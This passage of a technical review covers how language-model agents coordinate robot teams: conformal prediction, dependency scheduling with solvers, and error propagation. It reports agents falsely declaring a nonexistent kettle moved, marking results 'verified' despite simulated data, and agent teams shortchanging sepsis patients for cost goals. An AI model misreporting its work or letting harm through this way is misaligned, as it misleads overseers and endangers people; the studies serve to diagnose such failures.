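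Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the drop in overlap to references to things that neither robot had seen, which made up 337 of the 511 references in that team's messages (66%). When they left these references out, messages raised the overlap by 0.19. This supports the idea that accurate messages can make the robots' beliefs more similar.

However, the calculation probably exaggerates how much the agents' beliefs differed. If one agent mentions a trolley that neither has seen, the measure adds the trolley to the listener's beliefs but not to the speaker's. The trolley then counts as a difference between them, even if both agents make the same mistake and plan to use it.

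Some of the unseen objects were real. In one successful run, the four-legged robot's agent described where it had put a toy pineapple and told the humanoid's agent to place the toy food beside it. Two of the four things it named counted as unseen by both robots, although the toys existed. An agent may also name something in a plan before either robot has found it.

The other two measures don't have this problem with the speaker's beliefs, but their results are also discouraging. Only 12% of the first talking team's references told the partner about something new that the speaker had actually seen, and only 8% did with free messages. Belief-sensitive messaging scored −0.085 when messages took a turn and −0.232 when they were free. A score slightly below zero isn't necessarily bad, because agents sometimes need to mention things they both know about, for example to decide who will carry which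 cup. But with free messages, the agents often repeated nearly identical status reports, which explains some of the drop.

In the clearest failure, the robots had to move an electric kettle from the kitchen to the entryway as the first phase of a longer job, but the simulation never contained a kettle. The four-legged robot's agent immediately announced that the phase was done. The humanoid's agent replied that it couldn't find the kettle, but soon confirmed that the phase was complete. When the first agent then admitted that it hadn't found the kettle either, the humanoid's agent insisted that the kettle had already been moved. They skipped two further phases because they couldn't find the objects. At the end, the humanoid's agent reported taking the kettle from the entryway and putting it on a dining-room chair. The silent team had achieved 83% of the goals in this task, and the talking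 team achieved none.

Both agents had reported the truth at some point, but during their discussion they agreed on a false account. Checking the simulated entryway would have exposed the mistake, but asking either agent to confirm the account again would not have.

### Asking when several options remain

Robots can't settle every ambiguity among themselves, so they sometimes need to ask the person. Deciding when to ask is difficult. A language model gives each option a confidence score, but an option with a score of 0.9 isn't necessarily right nine times out of ten. Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to turn these scores into a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

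For a single decision, the method works like this:

1. Engineers collect M example tasks and record the correct option for each.
2. The model scores the options. Each example gets an error score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
3. For a target probability of 1 − α, the engineers sort the error scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
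4. In a new task, the set includes every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q.
5. If the set contains one option, the robot acts on it. If it contains more, the robot asks.

With 19 examples and a target of 90%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th-smallest error score is 0.7, the set includes every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. The arm robot's model might give a confidence of 0.48 to pushing the chairs to the table, 0.41 to arranging them in rows, and 0.11 to leaving them alone. The set would include the first two, so the robot would ask which one the person wants.

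A team makes many decisions, and one mistake can spoil the mission. If each of 20 decisions had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, therefore calibrate whole missions instead of single decisions. They calculate the error score for each example mission from the correct decision in which the model had the least confidence. The resulting threshold applies to every decision by every robot, and the promised probability covers the complete plan.

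The S-ATLAS planner has the robots choose actions in turn. Each robot's model receives the instruction, the earlier actions, and the choices other robots have already made in the current step. Each robot has its own set of options, so the person can see which robot needs help and what it is unsure about.

Before asking a person for help, the robots can restart the step and choose their actions in a different order. In one test, a water bottle was inside a closed fridge, and the first robot's set of possible actions contained going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When another robot chose first, its set contained only going to the fridge. Changing the order resolved two of the five uncertain cases that Wang, He and Kantaros tried. This can avoid a question, but it adds no information about what the person wants.

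### How often the robots had to ask

Wang, He and Kantaros tested S-ATLAS on 110 simulated household missions with 1 to 15 robots. Each robot chose from 28 possible decisions. These are the results with GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model:

| Target for correct plans | Correct plans | Decisions that needed help |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.59% | 4.44% |
| 95% | 96.57% | 8.1% |

The planner met both targets. With Llama 2 (7B), the share of decisions that needed help rose to 25% and 40%, so a weak model needs help more often to provide the same guarantee. Even the lower rates can mean frequent interruptions in a large team. If ten robots each make five decisions, a rate of 4.44% gives about two questions per mission.

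Separate sets are also much easier to compute than one set for the whole team. Two robots with 28 options each have 28² = 784 joint options, and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. In a two-robot test using Llama 3 (8B) and a 90% target, the robots needed help with 8% of decisions with separate sets and 30% when a central planner used joint sets.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- New missions must come from the same mix of tasks and environments as the examples.
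- The person must answer the robots' questions correctly.
- The robots must carry out each action without error.
- The planner must know where all the objects are, and the surroundings must not change by themselves.

The probability is also an average over possible sets of examples, so engineers who calibrate once and keep the threshold may get a somewhat higher or lower success rate. Wang, He and Kantaros assume identical robots to simplify their analysis, but they say the method also works if each robot has its own list of actions. A team like the one in the office would then need examples that include its particular mix of bodies and limits.

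Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) later tried to reduce the number of questions by changing the language model itself. In *CoFineLLM*, they trained a small model, Gemma 3 (1B), to plan for a single robot in a grid world. The training rewards correct answers and penalises wrong options that enter the set alongside the correct one. With a 95% target, the robot asked for help at 9.7% of steps, against 12.7% after ordinary training. It completed 49.8% of missions without any help, whether correctly or not, against 41.2%. In 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and a different layout, requests for help fell from 11.7% to 6.0% of steps. The plans were still correct in 98.1% of those missions, although the guarantee no longer applied.

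### Can this catch a confident mistake?

A robot asks only when its set contains more than one option. If the set contains a single wrong option, the robot acts on it without asking. The proof for S-ATLAS allows for this case and limits how often the correct plan can be missing from the sets. With a 90% target, the correct plan can still be missing in up to one mission in ten.

The risk can be much higher in tasks where the robot doesn't ask for help. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo, an earlier single-robot method on which S-ATLAS builds, with GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%. Its sets contained what the person wanted in 84.5% of 200 tasks. But it asked for help in 77.5% of tasks, including about half of those that weren't ambiguous. In the 45 tasks where it didn't ask, it was overconfident or wrong 35.3% of the time, or in about 16 tasks. The overall success rate hides this because it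 also includes all the tasks in which the person could choose from the set.

Liang and colleagues then had the model reason from similar solved examples before it scored the options. Needless questions fell from 51.3% to 6.4% of the unambiguous tasks, and the error rate when the robot was certain fell to 21.6%. However, the robot was certain more often, in 74 tasks, so it still made 16 confident mistakes (21.6% of 74).

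Conformal prediction can catch a confident mistake if the model makes the same kind of mistake in the calibration examples. Before its training, the Gemma model that Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros used was confidently wrong throughout the test questions. Calibration lowered the threshold so far that every prediction set included all six possible actions. The robot therefore asked for help at every step, which made it useless as an independent planner but kept it from acting on the model's mistakes.

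The robots can fail to catch a mistake that is rare or absent in the examples. Suppose every example for the office team comes from days when "ready" meant clean, and the models have learned to give that reading a very high score. The first time someone wants the room furnished, each robot's set may contain only one action, which fits the old meaning. If so, the robots will clear the floor without asking about the chairs.

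## When do the robots' subgoals conflict?

Robots can interpret an instruction the same way and still interfere with each other. Two subgoals conflict when the team could achieve either one alone but can't achieve both with the given plan. In the meeting room, the cleaning robot can vacuum an empty floor, and the arm robot can put eight chairs around the table. If the plan has them work at the same time, the cleaning robot will miss the crumbs under the chairs.

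### Four kinds of conflict

A conflict of order arises when one robot starts or stops too early for another robot's subtask. In a construction example from *DART-LLM* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the job fails if a dump truck drives off before the excavator has finished unloading soil, even though both machines can do their parts.

Subgoals can conflict when two robots need the same place or tool at once. In *LiP-LLM*, Obata, Aoki and colleagues (2024) found that other planners sometimes assigned robot arms to stack blocks at the same time, causing collisions. RoCo's collision checks catch such problems for arms around a table. Often the robots can go in any order, as long as they take turns.

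In a conflict of effect, one robot undoes another's work or uses up something the other needs. For example, the arm robot may drop crumbs on a floor that the cleaner has just vacuumed. *PIP-LLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated warehouse for testing, where shelves have limited space, so one delivery can fill the space needed for another. Changing the order of the work solves many of these conflicts. But if the cleaner's subgoal is "nothing on the floor" and the arm robot's is "eight chairs at the table", no order leaves both satisfied, because chairs stand on the floor. The coordinator then has to reword a subgoal, for instance by changing the cleaner's to "no crumbs on the floor".

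Finally, a subgoal can conflict with a condition on the whole task, such as "keep the exit clear". If the arm robot pushes the chairs against the wall that has the emergency exit, it achieves its subgoal but blocks the exit.

### A schedule that is too short

Suppose the cups are already gone and four subtasks remain:

| Subtask | Robot | Minutes | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the chairs to the wall | Arm robot | 5 | Nothing |
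| Vacuum the floor | Cleaning robot | 20 | Chairs at the wall |
| Put the chairs back | Arm robot | 10 | Vacuumed floor |
| Inspect the room | Drone | 3 | Chairs at the table |

A dependency graph shows this information as points and arrows. Each subtask is a point, and an arrow leads from it to any subtask that has to wait for it:

chairs out → vacuum → chairs back → inspect

The graph must not contain a loop, because two subtasks that wait for each other can never start. Here it is a single chain, so the job takes

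5 + 20 + 10 + 3 = 38 minutes

If the coordinator lists the same subtasks without any dependencies, all three robots can start immediately. The arm robot's two subtasks take 15 minutes in total, so the planned finish time is 20 minutes, when the cleaner is done. But the drone may photograph the room before anyone has tidied it, and the cleaner has to work around the chairs. The arm robot might even put the chairs "back" first, then move them to the wall and leave them there.

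If the coordinator only accounts for the chairs having to go out first, it produces a plan with an estimated time of 25 minutes, but the plan fails. The arm robot brings the chairs back between minutes 5 and 15, while the cleaner is still vacuuming.

Smaller subtasks could save some time. If the cleaner vacuums the room one half at a time, the arm robot can put back half the chairs while the cleaner does the second half. The job then takes 33 minutes, but the two robots have to work in the same room without getting in each other's way.

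### Leaving the schedule to a solver

The main remedy is to divide the planning between a language model and a conventional program called a solver. The language model lists the subtasks and their dependencies, which requires everyday knowledge, such as knowing that chairs get in the way of a vacuum cleaner. The solver then calculates the schedule.

*FLEET* describes a detailed version of this method. Its language model first writes a task graph, with a description, an estimated duration and a list of dependencies for each task. Given a second prompt, the model scores how well each robot fits each task, from 0 to 1. FLEET then rescales the scores for each task so that the best robot gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In a team of two, the rescaled scores are therefore 1 and 0 whether the original scores differed by a little or a lot.

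The solver receives all this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable x_ij is 1 if robot i does task j and 0 otherwise, and s_j is the time at which task j starts. The solver looks for the schedule that minimises

α·C_max + β·Σ C_i + λ·Σ c_ij·x_ij

where C_max is the time at which the whole job ends and C_i is the time at which robot i finishes its last task. The cost c_ij falls as the fit score rises, and it can also include travel. The weights α, β and λ set the importance of each part, with the main emphasis on finishing early.

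The schedule has to obey these rules:

- Exactly one robot does each task, and it must have the required capabilities.
- If task j depends on task k, which lasts d_k minutes, then s_j ≥ s_k + d_k.
- A robot does only one task at a time.
- The job ends only when every task has ended.

Given the dependencies in the table, the vacuuming can't start before minute 5, the chairs can't go back before minute 25, and the inspection can't start before minute 35. The earliest possible finish is therefore minute 38. For larger problems, FLEET can stop the solver after a set time, such as two minutes, and use the best schedule found so far. If the solver hasn't found one, FLEET assigns the tasks by auction.

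These rules don't cover every conflict. Since each task goes to exactly one robot, the solver can't assign a coalition of robots to one task. A dependency can make one task wait for another, but it can't make the drone hover overhead while the arm robot reaches for a cup. The rules also don't stop two robots from using the same space. The language model can add a dependency to keep them apart, but only if it detects the problem.

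### Does the solver help?

The researchers tested FLEET with two robots on three types of task from PARTNR, the household benchmark. These are the success rates, averaged over runs with GPT-4o and a smaller open model:

| Planner | Tasks in any order | Robots with different abilities | Tasks in a required order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-LLM | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FLEET | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
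| FLEET with an auction instead of the solver | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| FLEET without fit scores | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Decentralised baseline | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

SMART-LLM has no solver, but it did slightly better than FLEET when the order mattered, which is where a scheduler should help most. The paper doesn't give margins of error for these rates, so such small differences could be due to chance.

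The comparisons between versions of FLEET are more useful. The researchers attribute the rise from 0.26 to 0.49 on ordered tasks to the solver. However, the version with neither solver nor fit scores has exactly the same results as the decentralised baseline, so the two are probably the same system. If so, adding the solver also added the task graph, and some of the improvement may come from writing the dependencies down. The auction version also uses the dependencies and reached 0.44, so the nine-point gap between it and the full version is a better estimate of what the solver adds.

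The fit scores made the biggest difference when the robots had different abilities, raising success from 0.27 to 0.67. This is surprising, because a separate rule should already prevent the solver from choosing a robot that can't do the task. The fit scores, rather than the rule, seem to have prevented many of those choices.

The solver mainly minimises time, but the benchmark measured success. In trials with two robot dogs, the researchers report shorter schedules but give no figures. One dog had a thermal camera and the other an ordinary camera, and both had to examine a bucket of ice and a heat pad under a traffic cone. Only one dog could be at each place at a time, so in a good schedule they start at different places and then swap.

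### What other planners give the solver

Other planners divide the work differently:

| Planner | What the language model supplies | What conventional software does |
|---|---|---|
| DART-LLM | Subtasks, dependencies, and a robot or type of robot | Starts each subtask when its dependencies are complete |
| LiP-LLM | Skills and dependencies | Assigns the skills that are ready, one step at a time |
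| PIP-LLM | The starting situation and the goal, in PDDL | Finds the subtasks, works out the dependencies and assigns robots |
| FLEET | Subtasks, durations, dependencies and fit scores | Chooses robots and start times for the whole job |

DART-LLM's dependency lists help a small model considerably, although the system doesn't optimise anything. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested it on instructions for an excavator and two dump trucks. On the hardest level, success with Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.84 to 0.45 when the model didn't state dependencies. For GPT-4o it fell from 0.93 to 0.85, and for DeepSeek-R1 from 0.94 to 0.89. That level had only 22 instructions, so the differences for the two larger models amount to one or two instructions.

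In LiP-LLM, the language model chooses skills from a fixed list and then states which must come before which. These constraints form a graph, and if it contains a loop, the model must rewrite it. At each step, a linear program assigns the skills whose prerequisites are complete, preferring robots close to the object. Obata and colleagues leave out how long each skill takes. In the meeting room, their method could put the four subtasks in the right order, but it couldn't predict that they would take 38 minutes.

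LiP-LLM, RoCo and SMART-LLM were compared in a simulated home. In the hardest setting, three arms and two mobile robots had to move blocks between rooms. LiP-LLM succeeded in 31% of cases, SMART-LLM in 4% and RoCo in none, even though LiP-LLM used an older language model than the others. But when two arms received ambiguous instructions, LiP-LLM and RoCo both succeeded in 44% of cases. A solver can improve the assignment of tasks, but it doesn't help the language model interpret ambiguous instructions.

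Mendoza and colleagues also assign only subtasks whose predecessors are complete. Their linear program reruns whenever the coordinator runs, and it can reassign an unfinished subtask to a faster robot. A penalty discourages reassignments that would save very little time.

Some planners also represent shared resources. *OSDAG* (2026) includes both resource and ordering constraints in its graph. *IMR-LLM* uses a type of graph from factory scheduling that can link two operations because they need the same machine, without fixing which goes first. A first-in, first-out rule then decides the order, so the language model doesn't have to resolve these conflicts.

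PIP-LLM uses a program, not the language model, to work out which actions depend on each other. Engineers first define every action that the team can perform, with its preconditions and effects. The language model describes the starting situation and the goal, and a search program finds a sequence of actions without choosing any robots. Another program then compares the actions' preconditions and effects to find the dependencies. For example, opening one fridge doesn't affect opening another, so two robots can open them at the same time. Finally, an integer program chooses robots for each action. It first minimises the longest distance any robot travels, and then the total distance.

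On household tasks that required robots to combine their abilities, PIP-LLM succeeded in 87% of cases, compared with 78% for LaMMA-P and 26% for SMART-LLM. On vague instructions, the rates were 68%, 52% and zero. When Shi and colleagues had the language model, instead of the solver, assign the robots, the success rates stayed the same, but the longest distance rose by a little over a fifth.

The published procedure for finding dependencies can also miss some of them, because it links each action only to the most recent earlier action it depends on. Suppose the drone should inspect the room only after the table is cleared and the chairs are in place, and the plan lists the chairs after the table. In the resulting graph, the inspection depends only on the chairs, so the drone could take its pictures while cups are still on the table.

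### What a solver can't restore

If the language model leaves out a dependency, the solver cannot detect the omission. Optimisation can make the mistake worse. A planner that runs the subtasks in the order listed may get the right result by luck, but a solver that minimises time will run two subtasks in parallel whenever the graph allows it. In the meeting room, it would choose the 25-minute plan over the 38-minute one because nothing in its input shows that the shorter plan fails.

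An unnecessary dependency usually does less harm than a missing one, because it only delays the work unless it creates a loop. It therefore makes sense for the coordinator to include a dependency when it is unsure.

Huang, Shi and colleagues warn in *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) that a model may overlook important dependencies when it works directly from a person's description. Their system first rewrites the description using an expert's template, then lists the tasks, and finally identifies the dependencies between them. With GPT-4.1, the template raised the success rate from 78% to 93% across nine missions, each run five times. The template also makes other details explicit, such as when a task counts as finished, so clearer dependencies may explain only part of the improvement.

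Action definitions like those in PIP-LLM are another safeguard. If engineers define vacuuming as an action that requires an empty floor, the coordinator doesn't have to add that requirement for every new instruction. But the definitions take work to write, and an omission in them affects every plan. Shi and colleagues say that writing them is still very hard for language models. When they removed the definitions, PIP-LLM's success rate on vague instructions fell from 68% to 16%.

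The language model can also misstate the goal. In the warehouse, instructions with deliberate misspellings succeeded in only 70% and 80% of runs, while most of the others succeeded every time. The model sometimes treated a misspelled product name as a new product, so the solver had to plan for a product that didn't exist.

### Conditions that belong to no subtask

A dependency graph has no obvious place for "keep the exit clear", because the condition has to hold throughout the job and isn't a subtask that a robot can finish. The final inspection might miss a problem, because the arm robot would have put the chairs back at the table by then. The exit could have been blocked for about half an hour without appearing in any of the drone's pictures.

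Existing tools can handle some conditions. DART-LLM has a skill that marks an area as off limits for every robot, and the navigation software then plans routes around it. This could stop robots from parking in front of the exit, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the arm robot from leaving a chair there. In PIP-LLM, a person can add a rule about which robot does what, such as forbidding one robot to move a certain product. Engineers could write a similar rule about where robots may put things down to keep the exit clear.

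When each robot has its own agent, each agent may focus on its own subtask and leave the overall result to the others, so none of them may notice that the condition matters. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when bystanders don't help in an emergency because other people are present.

### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect among language-model agents rather than robots. The agents wrote software and consulting proposals, and all ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

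In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases. The business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people:

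(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents favoured.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

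More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting many views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had a language model check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams than with a single agent. Agents in teams often kept to their assigned part even when they saw a harmful result that a single agent would have tried to correct.

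The researchers then tried several changes to the team. This table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team and averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that gain the three behaviours statistically account for.

| Arrangement | Gain (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
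| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the complete program and could change anyone's part. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work. It seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

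The 84% figure is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task, but it doesn't prove the cause, because the researchers observed the three behaviours rather than assigning them at random. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that result was statistically uncertain.

These figures may not carry over to robot teams. Li and colleagues point out that tests of software agents often assume that every action succeeds, that agents can observe everything relevant, and that messages always arrive. Robots can't rely on any of this. Their agents may also have less opportunity to correct each other's work. For example, a cleaning robot's agent can notice that a chair is blocking an exit, but its robot can't move it.

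A central coordinator may still fail to protect the exit even though it has the whole instruction. In the study, the project manager also knew both goals, and its team did worse than a single agent. In the meeting room, it would be safer to give one agent explicit responsibility for the exit and the authority to stop the arm robot. The coordinator could also add a subtask in which the drone checks the exit as soon as the chairs are at the wall, while the cleaner waits for the result. If the check takes one minute, the whole job takes 39 minutes instead of 38.

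## How does one planning error spread through the team?

Robots can agree on the instruction, have compatible subgoals and carry out every subtask correctly, but still set up the room incorrectly because they all build on a mistake in the plan. For example, the coordinator might misread the calendar and plan for six people when eight are coming to the meeting.

### Following one mistake

| Stage | What happens to the mistake | What could reveal it |
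|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The coordinator notes "six participants" | Comparing the note with the calendar |
| Decomposition | The plan includes "put six chairs at the table" | Noticing that eight chairs go to the wall and only six come back |
| Allocation | The arm robot gets the subtask | Very little, because it can push six chairs as easily as eight |
| Shared state | The record shows "chairs at table: 6 of 6, done" | A note of where the target of six came from |
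| Motion | The arm robot moves six chairs without hitting anything | Nothing in the robot's own sensors |
| Inspection | The drone counts six chairs, as planned | Comparing the picture with the calendar instead of the plan |

The mistake becomes harder to notice as the work goes on. At first it is a single number that doesn't match the calendar. By the end, a subtask, an entry in the shared state and a neat row of chairs all match the wrong number.

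The error also takes longer to correct after the robots have acted on it. Changing the number in the plan takes a moment, but after the inspection, the arm robot has to bring two more chairs and the drone has to repeat its three-minute flight. Bringing the chairs takes 2.5 minutes if eight chairs take ten minutes.

Other mistakes show up sooner, as when the arm robot tries to lift a box that is too heavy for it. If the robots can't carry out a plan, it fails soon after they start, but if they can carry out a plan that does the wrong thing, there is rarely any sign of the mistake while they work.

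### Why a wrong plan passes the checks

The plan for six chairs would pass checks like RoCo's, which test only whether the robots can carry out a plan. Six is a valid number, and the arm robot can reach the chairs and push them along a clear path.

The drone's inspection is a better test because it uses a picture of the real room, but the coordinator compares that picture with a subgoal it wrote from the wrong number. A check can reveal an error only if it uses some information that the error hasn't changed. Here that information is in the calendar, which neither the coordinator nor the robots check again.

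A mistake about progress can be just as hard to catch. In RoCo, for example, the robots all waited even though the work was unfinished. If a coordinator wrongly treats the room as nearly ready and sends the arm robot to fetch a last cup that isn't there, the robot will at least report a problem. But the coordinator may then search for the cup instead of rechecking whether the rest of the room is ready.

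According to *DynaHMRC*, central coordinators such as COHERENT become more fragile as the team grows, because one model has to read every robot's reports. This can lead to redundant, inconsistent or infeasible actions. Checks of each robot's reach and skills should catch many of the infeasible actions, but a redundant action can pass all of these checks.

Records of failed software agents suggest that errors often start early and go uncorrected. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, which acted on it.

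In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify an answer noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified.

These figures need some caution because a language model did the annotation, and the researchers didn't measure how well it agreed with human annotators. They also studied only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents notice a contradiction and prevent a failure. But the figures suggest that giving a coordinator the right evidence isn't enough to prevent mistakes. In the meeting-room example, the coordinator could make the mistake even with the calendar in its prompt the whole time.

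### When every step has to be right

Suppose the decomposition is right with probability 0.9, the allocation is right with probability 0.9, and each of three robots does its part correctly with probability 0.95. If the job needs every step, the team succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.69

Perfect robots would raise this only to

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Perfect planning with the original robots would raise the team's chance of success to 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. In this example, eliminating planning errors helps more than eliminating the robots' errors, even though each robot looks fairly reliable by itself.

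The calculation assumes the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. That is often untrue. For example, an unusual instruction may make both decomposition and allocation harder, and a wet floor may stop all three robots.

If the robots always failed together, all three would succeed 95% of the time, and the team's success rate would be 0.81 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77. If no two robots ever failed on the same job, at least one would fail 15% of the time, and the team's rate would be 0.81 × 0.85 ≈ 0.69. Failures that coincide are less harmful here because one failure is enough to spoil the job, but they are a bigger problem when the robots are supposed to check each other.

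One error can also make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite a software agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, since they cause more failed edits. At the same overall error rate, clustered errors leave more runs without any errors, but make a run harder to recover once it goes wrong.

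The simple multiplication also leaves out recovery. To include it, Wang and colleagues use a model in which a run is correct, contains an error that someone can still fix, or has failed for good. At each step, a correct run has a 3% chance of acquiring an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If nobody ever corrects an error, only about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing for good. If an error has a 25% chance of being corrected at each step, about 60% do. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the chance of permanent failure depends on how long errors go uncorrected.

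### Missing information and false information

An error can also enter through the shared state after the coordinator has made a good plan. *IndoorR2X* (Yang, Teotia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three robots in simulated homes. Each robot had information only about the places it had visited and what was currently in view. Fixed cameras covered about half of each home, and a vision-language model turned their pictures into text.

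A central program combined these reports with the robots' own observations. For each object, it recorded the location, whether the object was open or switched on, where the information came from, and when it last changed. GPT-4.1 used this shared state to plan for the whole team.

| Information available to the planner | Success rate | Average distance travelled by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Robots don't share observations | 66% | 137 m |
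| Robots share observations | 92% | 99 m |
| Robots share observations, with camera and device reports | 92% | 88 m |
| The same, with those reports five steps late | 90% | 95 m |
| The same, with those reports ten steps late | 87% | 101 m |

Sharing the robots' observations made many more tasks succeed, while the cameras mainly shortened the search. But when reports were delayed by ten steps, the team succeeded less often and travelled slightly farther than it did without the cameras. The paper gives no margins of error for these results, so the small differences are uncertain.

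Yang and colleagues then introduced faults into the reports. When they removed every object the cameras had detected, the success rate stayed at 92%, although the robots travelled farther to find things. This is expected, since the table shows that the team also succeeded 92% of the time without any outside reports.

False reports did more damage than missing information. When the shared state listed devices as off although they were on, the success rate fell linearly as false reports increased. Missing information mostly made the robots search, but false information could make the planner leave out a necessary step, such as sending a robot to switch off a lamp that was listed as already off.

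Software agents have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials, but a wrong value that looked plausible in only 59%.

If the shared state has no entry for vacuuming the meeting room, the coordinator can ask the cleaning robot or wait. But if the state wrongly shows that the vacuuming is finished, the coordinator appears free to send the arm robot in with the chairs. The chairs then arrive too early, even though the dependency in the plan is correct and the solver obeys it.

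Missing information can be harmful, though. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the robots could look for objects that their tasks required. A robot that has to find a tennis racket will keep searching if the cameras miss it. But if the instruction is only "get the meeting room ready" and no report mentions a cup behind the projector, no robot has a reason to look there. The omission then has the same effect as a false report that the table is clear.

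The fault tests covered only missing detections and false device states. Yang and colleagues note that other mistakes, such as putting an object in the wrong room, may have different effects. They also tried the system with two physical robots, which used two web cameras to find their targets without searching every room. They don't report introducing faults in that trial.

### Does a coordinator catch errors?

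A coordinator can spread its own mistakes but also catch those made by others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements of software agents on work such as financial analysis, web research and programming. They used nine language models and gave each arrangement a similar computing budget.

In the central arrangement, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the agents' results before combining them. The independent agents received no messages from one another, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. These are the averages across all tasks:

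| Arrangement | Error amplification in the logs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator, with messages between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Discussion without a coordinator | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the factors of 4.4 and 17.2 from the text in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The factors don't mean that the teams failed 4.4 or 17.2 times as often as a single agent.

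Their other measure compares failed tasks directly:

A = E_team / E_single

Here E is the share of tasks that failed. Based on the success rates in the table, A for independent agents is

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18

and for the central coordinator it is about 1.01. Kim and colleagues give a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure, so they may have averaged it differently. In any case, the difference in failed tasks is far smaller than the difference between 4.4 and 17.2.

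The larger measure is also a poor guide to success. Discussion without a coordinator had a higher amplification factor than central coordination, but a slightly higher success rate. After accounting for other features of the arrangements, Kim and colleagues found no clear overall relationship between the factor and success. But their analysis was very unlikely to isolate one, because it used a single value of the factor for each arrangement across all the tasks.

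The breakdown of errors gives more direct evidence that a coordinator helps. The error rate for omitting information that an agent already had was 8.3% with a central coordinator and 24.1% with independent agents. For contradictions, the rates were 9.1% and 16.8%. A coordinator that reads several reports can notice when one lacks something or conflicts with another. Checking can also introduce errors, because agents can misinterpret messages or duplicate work. The rate of these coordination errors was 1.8% with a central coordinator and 12.4% when the agents could also message each other.

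### What happens when a message goes wrong?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They used fault injection, deliberately damaging messages between software agents. Depending on the run, a message was lost, too late, outdated, altered or incomplete.

They tested 100 tasks with three language models and three arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the worker's results reach the final decision | Success with a damaged message |
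|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Through a supervisor, which also makes the decision | 3.2% |
| Sequential | Through a separate agent that verifies them | 3.3% |
| Flat | Through the verifying agent and also by a direct link | 53.0% |

The "flat" arrangement is the sequential one with an extra link, not a group of equal agents that all talk to each other, as the name suggests. The hierarchy is very small, with one supervisor and one worker. The experiment therefore shows that a second route for information helps, but it provides little evidence about whether teams should have a leader. Wang and colleagues, who cite the study, also attribute the flat arrangement's success to the second route.

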